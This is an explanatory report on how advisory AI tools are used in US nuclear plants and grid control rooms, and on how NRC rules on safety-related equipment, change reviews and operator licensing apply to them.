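# Advisory and Non-Safety AI in Nuclear Plant and Power Grid Operations

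## Who decides in reactor and grid control rooms, and where AI tools are now used

Artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear plants and on power grids is mostly decision-support software, which gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the action to that person. AI here means machine-learning systems, including language models, that predict, recommend or generate. US plant owners have adopted such tools quickly since 2024, mainly to search technical records, judge the health of equipment and rank repair work. Their makers and users say these tools do not move a reactor's controls. People disagree about how much this limit matters, and understanding the disagreement requires knowing who decides what in a control room and in the offices around it.

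A US executive order of September 29, 2026 introduced the term "super intelligence", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has adopted it. The NRC's web page *Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to the same technologies the agency used to call AI.

### The reactor control room

A reactor's operators work at panels of gauges, screens and switches. They raise and lower power, start and stop pumps, and follow written procedures when an alarm sounds. The NRC licenses each operator individually, in one of two grades, according to its *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*. A reactor operator works the controls, while a senior reactor operator may work them and also directs the licensed work of others, as defined in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

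Candidates for an operator licence need several years of related experience and long training before they take a written exam and an operating test, part of which is on the plant's simulator. Plant owners draft about 90% of the exams for the NRC to approve, but NRC examiners administer every operating test. A licence is valid only at the plant where the operator trained and expires after six years unless the NRC renews it. Licence holders must also requalify every 24 months and pass an operating test each year. About 3,600 people hold active licences for US power reactors, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*.

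Senior operators on shift also judge whether equipment that the plant's licence requires can still do its job after someone reports a fault in it. Engineers supply much of the analysis for this judgement. If the equipment cannot do its job, the licence usually allows a fixed time, sometimes only hours, to restore it or begin shutting down.

Some control room decisions are automated. Every US power reactor has an automatic protection system with its own sensors, typically in three or four separate channels. The system compares pressure, temperature, neutron levels and other readings with fixed limits. When enough channels show a reading past its limit (two out of four is a common rule), the system inserts the control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. This shutdown is called a scram or a trip. Related circuits start emergency cooling pumps. Operators can also trigger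 a scram by hand, but the protection system works without any action from them.

The plant computer collects, displays and stores thousands of readings. It also calculates quantities that no single sensor measures, such as the core's total heat output. Operators use these figures all day. If the computer failed, the protection system could still shut the reactor down.

Further from the control panels, engineers study trends in the stored data, and maintenance planners decide which repairs to do this week and which can wait for the next refuelling outage, a shutdown that comes every 18 months or two years. Most of them do not need an operator's licence, but their choices affect the control room later, for example by influencing whether a pump starts on demand. Protection systems and most emergency equipment are legally classed as safety-related and must meet strict requirements, while software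 in an engineering office usually falls outside that class.

### The grid control centre

Power grids store little energy compared with what flows through them, so generation has to match demand from second to second. In North America, this balance keeps the frequency of the alternating current close to 60 hertz. Grid control centre staff, called system operators, use remote sensors to monitor lines, substations and power plants across one or more states.

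On the grid, too, the fastest actions are automatic. Protective relays detect a short circuit and disconnect the line in a fraction of a second, and a control program adjusts the output of selected power plants every few seconds. System operators handle actions that take minutes or hours. They call up generators, redirect flows, approve lines for maintenance and, if nothing else works, order utilities to cut customers off. At least every 30 minutes, someone must carry out a real-time assessment, which uses a computer model to check whether the system would survive the loss of a line or generator. System operators therefore depended on software to understand the state of the grid long before machine learning added forecasts and recommendations.

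The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent federal agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit company overseen by FERC, writes and enforces grid reliability standards, which become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. NERC also certifies the grid's system operators by examination, whereas a federal agency licenses reactor operators.

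### What US plants use in late 2026

US nuclear plants have taken up AI quickly for an industry that changes slowly. In October 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the country's 94 power reactors had received an offer during the year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, a survey by the consultancy ScottMadden, covers more than 60 deployments, including pilots, at more than 10 US operators. Roughly 60% of those deployments are in active use but have no quantified operating benefit.

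In November 2024 the utility Pacific Gas & Electric announced that it was installing document-search software from Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, at its Diablo Canyon plant. Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) described it as the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant, intended to cut searches through technical records from hours to seconds.

Atomic Canyon then built the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, and made it available to the whole US fleet in August 2026. It worked with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which promotes safety in reactor operations; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association. NIVA consists of two assistants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). One uses regulatory guides, industry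 standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other searches operating experience, the industry's shared record of past faults and events, by meaning as well as keyword. Atomic Canyon trained the retrieval models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. Plants piloted the assistants for six months, and early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 sites.

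A third assistant, for troubleshooting, is intended not only to find documents but also to produce "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions", according to *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation to an NRC symposium by an EPRI manager of the project. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International expects the assistant to suggest possible points of failure, with citations so that engineers can check each suggestion against plant records before they act. At the August launch, Atomic Canyon was aiming for a pilot before the end of 2026. EPRI has a similar tool of its own in beta testing, a chatbot called TroubleBot. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026) showed how TroubleBot takes a statement of the problem and returns a table of supporting and refuting evidence, with the document and page for each item.

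Nuclearn, a start-up founded in 2021, sells a wider range. Its first product automates the handling of the problem reports that every plant must collect and resolve. In July 2026 it added Equipment AI, which connects sensor data, work history and plant documents so that engineers can diagnose an alarm in minutes, according to a company announcement that Marlin (2026) reposted on a forum for nuclear workers in *Nuclearn Launches Equipment AI for Real-Time Alarm Diagnosis and Insight*. It is unclear how many plants use Nuclearn's software. The Spectrum article reported more than 65 US partners, while Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* reported more than 65 reactors worldwide. Both numbers appear to come from the company, and a partner is not necessarily a reactor.

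The AI tools closest to the machinery are used for condition monitoring, which means continuously judging the health of equipment from sensor data. Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle plant in Georgia, has presented a system that predicts the health of individual components from sensor readings, past work orders and EPRI's maintenance strategies. A second model predicts the priority of each new problem report. A third, still in development, is meant to predict scrams and forced power reductions, and the company was reconsidering its choice of model when it described the project. At Constellation's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, AI flagged badly calibrated sensors before they caused costly power reductions, according to Verdantix's *Nuclear's Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*, a blog post from an analyst firm. Constellation and Southern Nuclear have also worked with the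 developer, Blue Wave AI Labs, on software that forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave that work an innovation award, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025).

Direct control has so far been limited to research, and none of the commercial tools above do it. *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (Nuclear News, July 2026) described an experiment in which a remote system automatically adjusted the power of a small reactor at Purdue University. The researchers then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and reward, to make the control loop more autonomous.

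### "Nowhere near operations"

According to the Spectrum article, the language models from Nuclearn and NIVA "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects AI to make no decisions about plant operation in the short or long term because of the regulation and risk involved. He expects people to stay involved for a very long time. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, one of Nuclearn's founders told the interviewer, "You're always in control", and users verify and edit the output before they submit anything.

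All of this is accurate if "operations" means the controls, but it is less helpful as an account of what the tools are for. EPRI's stated aims for NIVA include "decision support", and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reported that the assistant should help plant operators with decision-making and problem-solving. An engineer who uses Equipment AI on a live alarm is working on the running plant. Southern Nuclear's own assistant, a separate product that Spectrum's sentence did not cover, comes even closer to the running of the plant. The company's sample question comes from an operator who wants relevant operating experience on an electric fire pump before an upcoming surveillance, the periodic test that shows whether the pump works. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025), a company manager's promotional account, describes the same assistant as a regular tool of the teams that respond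 to equipment problems.

The trade association responds to worries about this by pointing to human oversight. Slider and Voelsing (2025), in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, told an NRC workshop that the industry had hundreds of uses for AI across all plant departments, with a person validating the output and making the decision. They added that many current uses, such as finding information and automating administrative tasks, fall outside NRC requirements. Both statements can be true even if people do less of the work. ScottMadden's consultants already ask whether every problem report still needs to go to the screening committee, and they describe employees moving from doing the analysis to reviewing exceptions. Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering society IEEE, listed "overreliance on AI models we don't fully understand" among the dangers for nuclear power in *Nuclear Power for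 AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, published by Communications of the ACM.

### A pump repair that could wait

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A standby pump sits idle for most of the year but must move cooling water in an emergency. During a routine test, its bearing vibrates slightly more than it used to. An AI tool analyses the vibration readings, the pump's repair history and the record of similar pumps, and advises that the repair can wait for the refuelling outage, seven months away. An engineer finds this reasonable and agrees. The planner gives the repair slot to another job. The senior operator on shift accepts the engineer's view and keeps the pump listed as fit for service. Four months later, a fault elsewhere trips the reactor, the automatic system starts the pump, and the bearing fails within the hour.

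Nobody lost any formal authority. The tool operated no valves and reported to people, who made each decision. The failure does not show that the advice was bad, because repairs can introduce new faults and a careful engineer working alone might well have let the bearing run.

Who made the decision depends on how the engineer came to agree with the tool, which the paperwork may not show. Suppose the engineer had accepted the last two hundred recommendations, had four minutes for each one, and saw the vibration data only in the tool's summary. The signature would then have added almost nothing, and a different output from the tool would have led to a different repair schedule. If the engineer instead looked at the raw readings, overruled the tool about one time in ten, and had independent reasons to leave this bearing alone, then the engineer made the decision.

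The difference between them is reliance, the degree to which a person's action depends on a tool's output. Heavy reliance is not bad in itself, since people should follow a tool when it is right. But at some point a tool may have de facto control, meaning its output determines what people do even though a person formally decides. The pump case raises the questions of whether that point exists in practice, how anyone would measure it, and whether a regulator should then treat the advice as control.

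## What "safety-related" means and what non-safety software escapes

Whether anyone outside a US nuclear plant reviews an AI tool before it enters service depends more on the tool's legal classification, safety-related or non-safety, than on how much people use it. Most AI tools now in US plants count as non-safety, and the rules for those are much looser.

### What "relied upon" refers to

The NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, in section 50.2 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), defines safety-related structures, systems and components as those "relied upon to remain functional during and following design basis events" for any of three purposes. The first is to keep the reactor coolant pressure boundary (the vessel, pipes and valves that hold the cooling water) intact. The second is to allow operators to shut the reactor down and keep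 it safely shut down. The third is to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people outside the plant to radiation doses comparable to the regulatory guideline values.

Safety-related equipment under 10 CFR 50.2 includes only what is "relied upon" during design basis events, the accidents and disturbances that a plant's designers had to show it could withstand, such as a large pipe break. "Relied upon" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday English. Engineers calculate the course of each event in a safety analysis, assuming that certain equipment works and leaving out the rest. The equipment they count on is "credited", which makes it safety-related. Operators may use the plant computer all day, but it is non-safety because the analysis does not credit it.

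The NRC described the same logic in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in July 2026, which treats the choice of design basis events as the step that identifies which equipment needs stricter quality controls. The agency also acknowledged that 50.2 does not define "design basis event". Reviewers have traditionally taken the list of these events from a chapter of the NRC's standard review plan, which suits large water-cooled reactors. The NRC's glossary entry *Safety-related* extends the term to procedures and controls as well as hardware, but the test is still whether they have to function during and after a design basis event.

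There is a good reason to regulate non-safety software less strictly. If the safety analysis does not rely on a piece of software, the plant should survive an accident with that software switched off. Regulators can then concentrate on the equipment that has to work when everything else has failed. This reasoning is weaker for software that gives wrong advice than for software that stops. In the pump case in the previous section, the safety analysis relied on the pump but not on the AI tool, yet the tool's advice affected whether the pump was fit to run.

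The "safety-related" label has misdirected attention before. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the relief valve that stuck open had not been classified as safety-related because a block valve behind it could stop a leak. The block valve was not classified as safety-related either, because the relief valve stood in front of it.

### "Important to safety" and the four risk categories

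The rules also use a broader phrase, "important to safety", which appears throughout Appendix A of Part 50, the General Design Criteria. These criteria set minimum design requirements for water-cooled reactors. The phrase covers all safety-related equipment and some non-safety equipment whose failure would matter, such as fire protection. Exactly what it covers is unclear. In the introduction to Appendix A, the NRC acknowledges that some design requirements for this equipment are not yet suitably defined, but it expects applicants to consider them anyway.

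Section 50.69 recognises more systematically that the safety-related label may not match actual risk. The NRC's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* divides equipment into four Risk-Informed Safety Classes (RISC). A function is safety significant if losing it could seriously harm safety margins, raise risk or weaken defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection.

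| Category | Legal class | Function | Main consequence for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | Safety significant | All the usual requirements stay in force |
| RISC-2 | Non-safety | Safety significant | The owner must make sure the equipment performs as the risk study assumes, monitor it and report failures |
| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low significance | Appendix B and several other rules fall away, but testing and repair duties remain |
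| RISC-4 | Non-safety | Low significance | The owner may drop most of the remaining special requirements |

The scheme is voluntary, but the NRC must approve an owner's sorting process through a licence amendment. The process starts from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. A panel then sorts whole systems. It must include expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering, but not in how people use software.

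RISC-2 is the existing category that best fits a non-safety tool people rely on heavily. The categorization must reasonably reflect current operating practices, and the owner must review it at least once every two refuelling outages, so daily use has some influence on the category, unlike under 50.2. A panel could decide that an advisory system performs a safety significant function, but only if it first regarded the software as a plant system, and an application on an engineer's laptop is unlikely to reach a panel.

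The NRC's newer Part 53, an optional set of rules for commercial plants, has a similar middle category. Its change-control section separates equipment that is "non-safety-related but safety-significant" from ordinary non-safety equipment. Under that section, an owner needs NRC approval to move safety-related equipment into either category.

### What the label brings with it

Safety-related equipment falls under Appendix B of Part 50, a set of quality assurance requirements that the NRC's predecessor adopted in 1970. The owner must control the equipment's design, purchase, construction, testing and repair, keep records of the work, and find and correct faults. Someone other than the original designer must check the design. These duties extend to suppliers, so a company selling safety-related software must either work under a qualifying quality programme or have its product go through a special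 acceptance process.

Appendix B fits machine learning poorly. In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC reported complaints that the text reflects 1970s technology and does not explicitly address digital systems or software quality, so applicants depend on guidance that they may interpret differently. A developer of a safety-related machine-learning system would have to show in advance how it behaves in rare conditions with little data. Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their products advisory and non-safety, because doing so avoids that problem.

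Safety-related instruments and electronics must also meet a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, IEEE 603. The edition depends on the plant's age, as the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) sets out:

- Plants with construction permits from before 1971 may follow their original licensing basis or the 1991 edition.
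- Plants with permits issued between January 1971 and May 1999 may use an older standard, IEEE 279, or the 1991 edition.
- Applications filed since May 13, 1999 must meet the 1991 edition.

The older standard covers only the protection system, while IEEE 603 covers safety systems as a whole, including their power supplies.

Independence is the IEEE 603 requirement that matters most for advisory software. A single failure must not defeat a safety function, redundant channels must not be able to disable one another, and a fault in a non-safety system must not stop a safety system from working. An advisory tool can therefore use readings from a protection channel only through an isolation device, which keeps a short circuit or software fault on the tool's side from reaching the channel. The device protects the channel's electronics but does not stop an engineer from acting on the tool's conclusions.

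### A new advisory tool under 50.59

Plant owners often change their plants without asking the NRC first. The test in 10 CFR 50.59 determines which changes need prior approval. It is based on the final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant and shows that it meets the rules. Under NRC guidance, the owner first checks whether 50.59 applies, then screens the change, and then does a full evaluation if the change needs one.

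In the screening, the owner's engineers check whether a modification counts as a change. The NRC's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines a change as a modification that affects a design function, the way people perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. The engineers would probably conclude that the pump adviser from the previous section affects no design function and install it, because it reads stored vibration data, appears nowhere in the safety analysis report and leaves the pump's design as it was. Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, the owner does not have to report a modification that is screened out.

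A control room tool can be different. Suppose an owner installs software that recommends the next step to operators after a steam generator tube rupture, an accident in which radioactive water leaks into the plant's steam system. The safety analysis assumes that operators isolate the damaged steam generator within a certain time, and the report's descriptions of procedures include such assumed actions and response times. An emergency procedure that directs operators to consult the software would therefore affect how they perform a task the safety analysis relies on, and the owner would have to answer eight questions.

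1. *Does the change more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident?* Operators consult this software only after the tube has burst, so the answer is no. Software that advised on feedwater settings in normal operation would need more thought, because bad settings can trip the reactor.
2. *Does it more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction?* Bad advice could lead operators to stop a pump they need. The endorsed guidance treats a doubling of the likelihood as more than minimal, but engineers seldom have a failure rate for advice, so they would probably argue from training, backup displays and the written procedure. Wiring can also decide the matter. NRC staff wrote in 1999 that invalidating requirements for redundancy, diversity or separation counts as more than a minimal increase.
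3. *Does it more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident?* Consequences here mean radiation doses. If crews on the simulator take longer with the software than the analysis allows, more radioactivity escapes, and the owner may need approval.
4. *Does it more than minimally increase the consequences of a malfunction?* The engineers repeat the dose question for cases in which something else fails too, such as a relief valve that sticks open during the accident.
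5. *Does it create the possibility of a new type of accident?* A display with no path to the plant's machinery is unlikely to do so. Software that could open valves might.
6. *Does it create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result?* This is a hard question for software. If the analysis covers one failed display while the others stay correct, a fault that puts the same wrong advice on every screen has a different result.
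7. *Does it exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material?* The barriers are the fuel's metal cladding, the coolant boundary and the containment building. Advice on procedure steps leaves their limits alone.
8. *Does it depart from a method of evaluation in the safety analysis report?* This software plays no part in the safety calculations, so the answer is no. If an owner replaced a calculation method described in the report with a machine-learning model, the answer would be yes unless the NRC had approved the model for that use. An owner who alters only part of an existing method can avoid approval if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

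If any answer is yes, the owner must obtain a licence amendment before using the tool. If every answer is no, the owner can go ahead, provided that the change does not require new technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. The owner keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a brief description of the change and a summary of the evaluation at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore learn of the tool long after operators have started using it.

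None of the eight questions asks how heavily people will depend on the tool, and the answers describe the tool only as it is when installed. Operators who cross-check every recommendation in the first month may have stopped by the third year, but this change in habits would not trigger a new evaluation unless the owner changed the software or the procedure. A new version of the model would need its own screening.

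The evaluation imposes real constraints where the software affects something the safety analysis describes. The pump adviser avoids the evaluation because the analysis assumes a working pump and does not cover how an engineer chooses a repair date. Section 50.59 also does not apply where another rule sets more specific criteria, and maintenance work has its own rule.

### The case that little review is needed

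Walker, Agarwal and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre, observed in *Assessment of Cloud-based Applications Enabling a Scalable Risk-informed Predictive Maintenance Strategy* (2023) that many nuclear AI applications concern non-safety components, such as the steam turbine and its support systems. They expected these to need little or no regulatory restriction or approval, and thought AI would probably enter plants through such components.

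This forecast has held up well, as US plants have quickly taken up such tools since. But the argument covers less than it seems to, because non-safety software that analyzes data from a turbine differs from non-safety software that analyzes data from a safety-related valve, and the report's own trial involved a valve. Walker and colleagues trained models on data from a boiling water reactor's safety relief valve and used them to predict future readings. Section 50.2 expressly includes such valves in the reactor coolant pressure boundary. Two of the report's authors also worked for Blue Wave AI Labs, which sells such software.

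The NRC's staff have been only a little more cautious. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported in February that Matt Dennis, a senior NRC data scientist, said a review had found the existing rules "fairly flexible enough to adapt". Later that year, Dennis's *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) reported that contractors had found potential gaps in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the rules. The gaps fell into eight groups, including implied manual actions, special computations, and training and human factors. Existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill them.

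The working group favoured various kinds of guidance, and ranked new rulemaking and leaving everything as it was among its least preferred responses. Dennis also said that without guidance, both applicants and evaluators find it hard to judge whether an AI submission is complete. This difficulty does not arise for a tool whose review ends at the 50.59 screening, because no submission is made.

### What still reaches non-safety software

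Non-safety software is still subject to rules, some because of the safety systems it connects to and others because of the work people do with it.

The isolation requirement already described applies to any tool that takes data from a safety channel. Federal cybersecurity rules also require owners to protect digital systems that support safety, security and emergency preparedness. Owners usually place these systems on networks that office software cannot reach, so a tool that runs in a vendor's cloud typically works from a copy of the plant's data.

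Appendix B still governs work on safety-related equipment when the software is outside it. If a safety-related pump has a fault, the owner must identify and correct it promptly, whatever an AI tool advised. An inspector can challenge a poor decision to postpone the repair, and the owner cannot defend it by saying the software recommended it. The definitions in Part 50 may also cover some of the software. Under the NRC's rule on reporting defects during construction, a "basic component" includes safety-related analysis and consulting services associated with the hardware. A companion rule covers operating plants. If an owner used an AI vendor's output as the safety-related analysis, the vendor could have to report defects and the owner would need to assure the quality of the work. Owners avoid this by treating the output as a suggestion that a qualified engineer verifies, which makes them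 rely heavily on that verification.

The Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires owners to monitor whether maintenance keeps equipment working. It covers safety-related equipment and three kinds of non-safety equipment: equipment that operators use in emergency procedures or that helps to limit accidents, equipment whose failure could disable a safety-related system, and equipment whose failure could trip the reactor. The rule could cover the control room software in the tube rupture example if operators actually use it in emergency procedures. It affects the pump adviser indirectly, because the owner must track the pump's failures, and a run of them would eventually expose bad advice. Before maintenance, the owner must also assess the risk of taking equipment out of service, and plant staff may use software for that assessment.

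The NRC reviews human factors when it examines a new control room or a licence amendment application. Specialists check whether displays, procedures, staffing and training let operators do their tasks, usually with evidence from simulator trials. When an owner installs a tool under 50.59, without an amendment, its own staff do any human-factors work, and the NRC sees that work only if an inspector asks.

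Much therefore depends on inspection. NRC inspectors can examine how a plant finds and corrects problems, maintains equipment and justified its 50.59 decisions, and AI advice now enters into all three. In February 2026, the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes that, with others already under way, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The Commission approved the staff's proposals on March 25, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The 38% also includes efficiencies from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, as the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains. The standard programme was 2,012 hours a year for a site with two pressurised water reactors, so the cut would leave about 1,250 if applied evenly.

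The staff had evidence for the reduction. Yearly counts of the events most likely to lead to core damage had fallen by about 60% since 2000, and the average number of scrams since 2020 was about half that of the early 2000s. The NRC is also keeping at least two resident inspectors at every operating site and will continue to inspect all the same subjects. But the changes include fewer inspection hours on how plants identify and resolve problems, and a different threshold for which minor issues inspectors write up, though owners must still correct those issues. At least one staff member formally objected to the new threshold, in an objection the agency has not published. The performance record behind the decision comes almost entirely from years before plants used generative AI, so it is little evidence of how well AI-assisted maintenance decisions will turn out.

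### Graded categories in other countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide SSG-30 and the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61226 start from functions, while 50.2 starts from equipment. Engineers list the functions the plant must be able to perform, then grade each one by how bad the consequences would be if it failed and by how soon and how often the plant would need it. SSG-30 has three safety categories. IEC 61226 applies the same idea to instrumentation and control, with categories A, B and C, and assigns each system a class that matches the functions it performs. Many regulators and designers outside the United States use one or both.

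In these schemes, providing information can count as a function. SSG-30 assigns its lowest category to the monitoring needed to give plant staff and emergency services reliable information in an accident, unless another criterion puts it higher. Under IEC 61226, an indication that operators need for an essential manual action can have the same category as the action. A display that starts no equipment may therefore still have to meet some nuclear requirements, which are strictest for category A and lightest for category C.

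American practice differs less than this suggests. Since the early 1980s, NRC guidance has sorted accident-monitoring instruments into three grades, with the strictest for readings that operators need for credited manual actions. The larger difference is in ordinary advisory software, for which the US rules have no routine lower grade. A graded scheme at least requires an engineer to ask which category the function belongs to. The pump adviser might still be unclassified, because deciding when to service a bearing is not closely related to the functions in the standards.

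### What is changing in 2026

Three NRC documents could move these boundaries, and so far none has changed the position of advisory software at operating plants.

The December 2025 proposal on IEEE 603 would add the standard's 2018 edition to the rules. The main new requirement, which follows existing Commission policy, is that developers of safety systems explicitly address common-cause failure, in which one flaw disables several supposedly independent channels. The proposal would also update the cross-reference in 50.69. The comment period closed in February 2026, but 50.69 still cited only the 1991 edition in early July. The NRC said the change would not alter which systems the safety analysis reports of operating plants cover, so non-safety tools would remain outside the standard.

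The NRC issued the final version of Regulatory Guide 1.261 on June 11, 2026, according to the Federal Register notice. The guide endorses an industry method that replaces the criteria in 50.59 with ones based more directly on risk. It is meant for plants licensed under a particular risk-based approach for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant, so today's operating plants cannot simply switch to the method. Even owners of the plants it is meant for must request an exemption from 50.59 to use it.

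The July 2026 proposal is much wider. The NRC published it on July 16 with a 45-day comment period (NRC, 2026). Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the Commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Until a final rule takes effect, the existing definition and the eight questions still apply.

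Its first relevant change would define "design basis event" and a separate class of rarer events "beyond" the design basis. Draft guidance would sort events into these two classes mainly by how often their initial causes occur. Because design basis events determine which equipment is safety-related, reclassifying an event as beyond the design basis could reduce the amount of safety-related equipment. The definitions would be mandatory for new applications filed 180 days or more after the rule takes effect, while existing owners could choose whether to adopt them.

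The proposal would also let owners answer the first two of the eight questions using a probabilistic risk assessment's estimates of the change in the frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactivity. The risk model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the owner would still have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth. Full coverage is difficult for advisory software because, although risk models include estimates of human error, few are likely to represent how an operator's error rate changes when a screen suggests the answer.

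The eighth question would change the most. An owner could adopt a new method of safety calculation without prior approval if the NRC had already approved the owner's programme for verifying and validating that method and measuring its uncertainty. The NRC presented this as a move from reviewing each model to reviewing how an organisation shows that its models are credible, and cited similar steps by the Food and Drug Administration. Each evaluation method would need its own approved programme, which limits the freedom considerably. Still, a machine-learning model that met an approved programme's criteria could be used in the safety analysis itself without the licence amendment it would normally need today.

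## Where advice ends and control begins in a reactor control room

Classification rules cover equipment, while separate licence conditions govern who may move a reactor's controls and who must agree before anyone else does something that could change the reactor's power. The claim that a tool is merely advisory is strongest under these conditions, because the law defines "controls" much more narrowly than everyday speech does.

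### Who may move the controls

*§ 50.2 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations defines a reactor's controls as "apparatus and mechanisms, the manipulation of which directly affects the reactivity or power level". Reactivity describes how far the chain reaction is from steady. Power rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. The definition covers the switches that move the control rods and the equipment that changes how much boron, a neutron absorber, is in the cooling water.

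The boundary is less clear than the wording suggests. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-67* (1997) arose from a case at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, where applicants for an operator licence had to make at least five significant control manipulations on the real reactor. The owner had counted a single 30% power reduction as three of the five. It had also asked other plants about their practice and received a wide range of answers. The NRC found a violation. Its examples of acceptable manipulations included manual control of feedwater during startup, which affects the chain reaction only through the water's temperature.

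Section 50.54, as published in the eCFR, uses this definition in its licence conditions. Only licensed operators and senior operators may manipulate the controls, with a narrow exception for trainees. Under paragraph (j), unlicensed staff may operate other equipment that "may affect" reactivity or power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. In a pressurised water reactor, for example, a technician who opens a large steam valve in the turbine building cools the reactor's water, which raises the reactor's power. A licensed person must be at the controls throughout operation, with a senior operator in the control room, and the owner must name licensed senior operators to direct the other operators. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift.

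Software that only recommends falls outside these conditions, which govern who acts and who consents but not where an operator gets the idea for an action. The program is not a control, because reading a screen does not move a rod or dilute boron. Part 55 of the same regulations requires any "person" who performs an operator's function to hold a licence, but Part 50's definition of a person covers individuals, companies and public bodies, not programs. Advisory software could arguably count as apparatus that "may affect" reactivity, since operators act on it, but this would change little because a licensed operator who follows the advice consents to the action by taking it.

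The condition on directing the crew comes closest to restricting advisory software, because a program that told operators what to do, step after step, would be doing part of a senior operator's job. But the owner still complies as long as a licensed senior operator remains responsible for that job.

Part 53, a newer and optional set of rules, is looser about consent. *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires only that a licensed person monitor plant conditions while someone operates equipment that may affect reactivity. A plant may also adjust its output to follow demand, provided that a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with tighter limits than usual can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safety. Software at a Part 53 plant may therefore lawfully have a power of refusal that the consent rule in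 Part 50 gives to a licensed person.

### Scales of automation

Engineers who study automation usually treat the boundary between advice and control as a matter of degree. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, in roughly these terms:

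1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lays out all the options.
3. It cuts the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation once a person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and always reports afterwards.
8. It goes ahead and reports only on request.
9. It goes ahead and reports only when the program determines that it should.
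10. It goes ahead without regard to the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are advice in the strict sense. At level 6 and above, the machine acts unless someone stops it, which may not be possible.

For control rooms, the more useful part of the 2000 paper is its division of work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, if the system was reliable enough. They were much more cautious about letting a system choose an action when a wrong choice could injure people. They wanted designers to consider first how automation would affect the person's workload, skill and awareness of the situation.

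These levels describe what a machine is designed to do. If a crew follows every recommendation from a level 4 adviser, the plant will behave much as it would with level 5 software.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, has a shorter scale of five "notional" levels. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, "insight", AI helps with optimisation, operational guidance or business processes that would not affect plant safety, security and control. At level 2, "collaboration", algorithms make recommendations that could affect those things, and a human decision-maker vets the recommendations and carries them out. At level 3, "operation", algorithms decide and act under human oversight, and level 4 is full autonomy. The NRC expected that higher levels might need more regulatory scrutiny.

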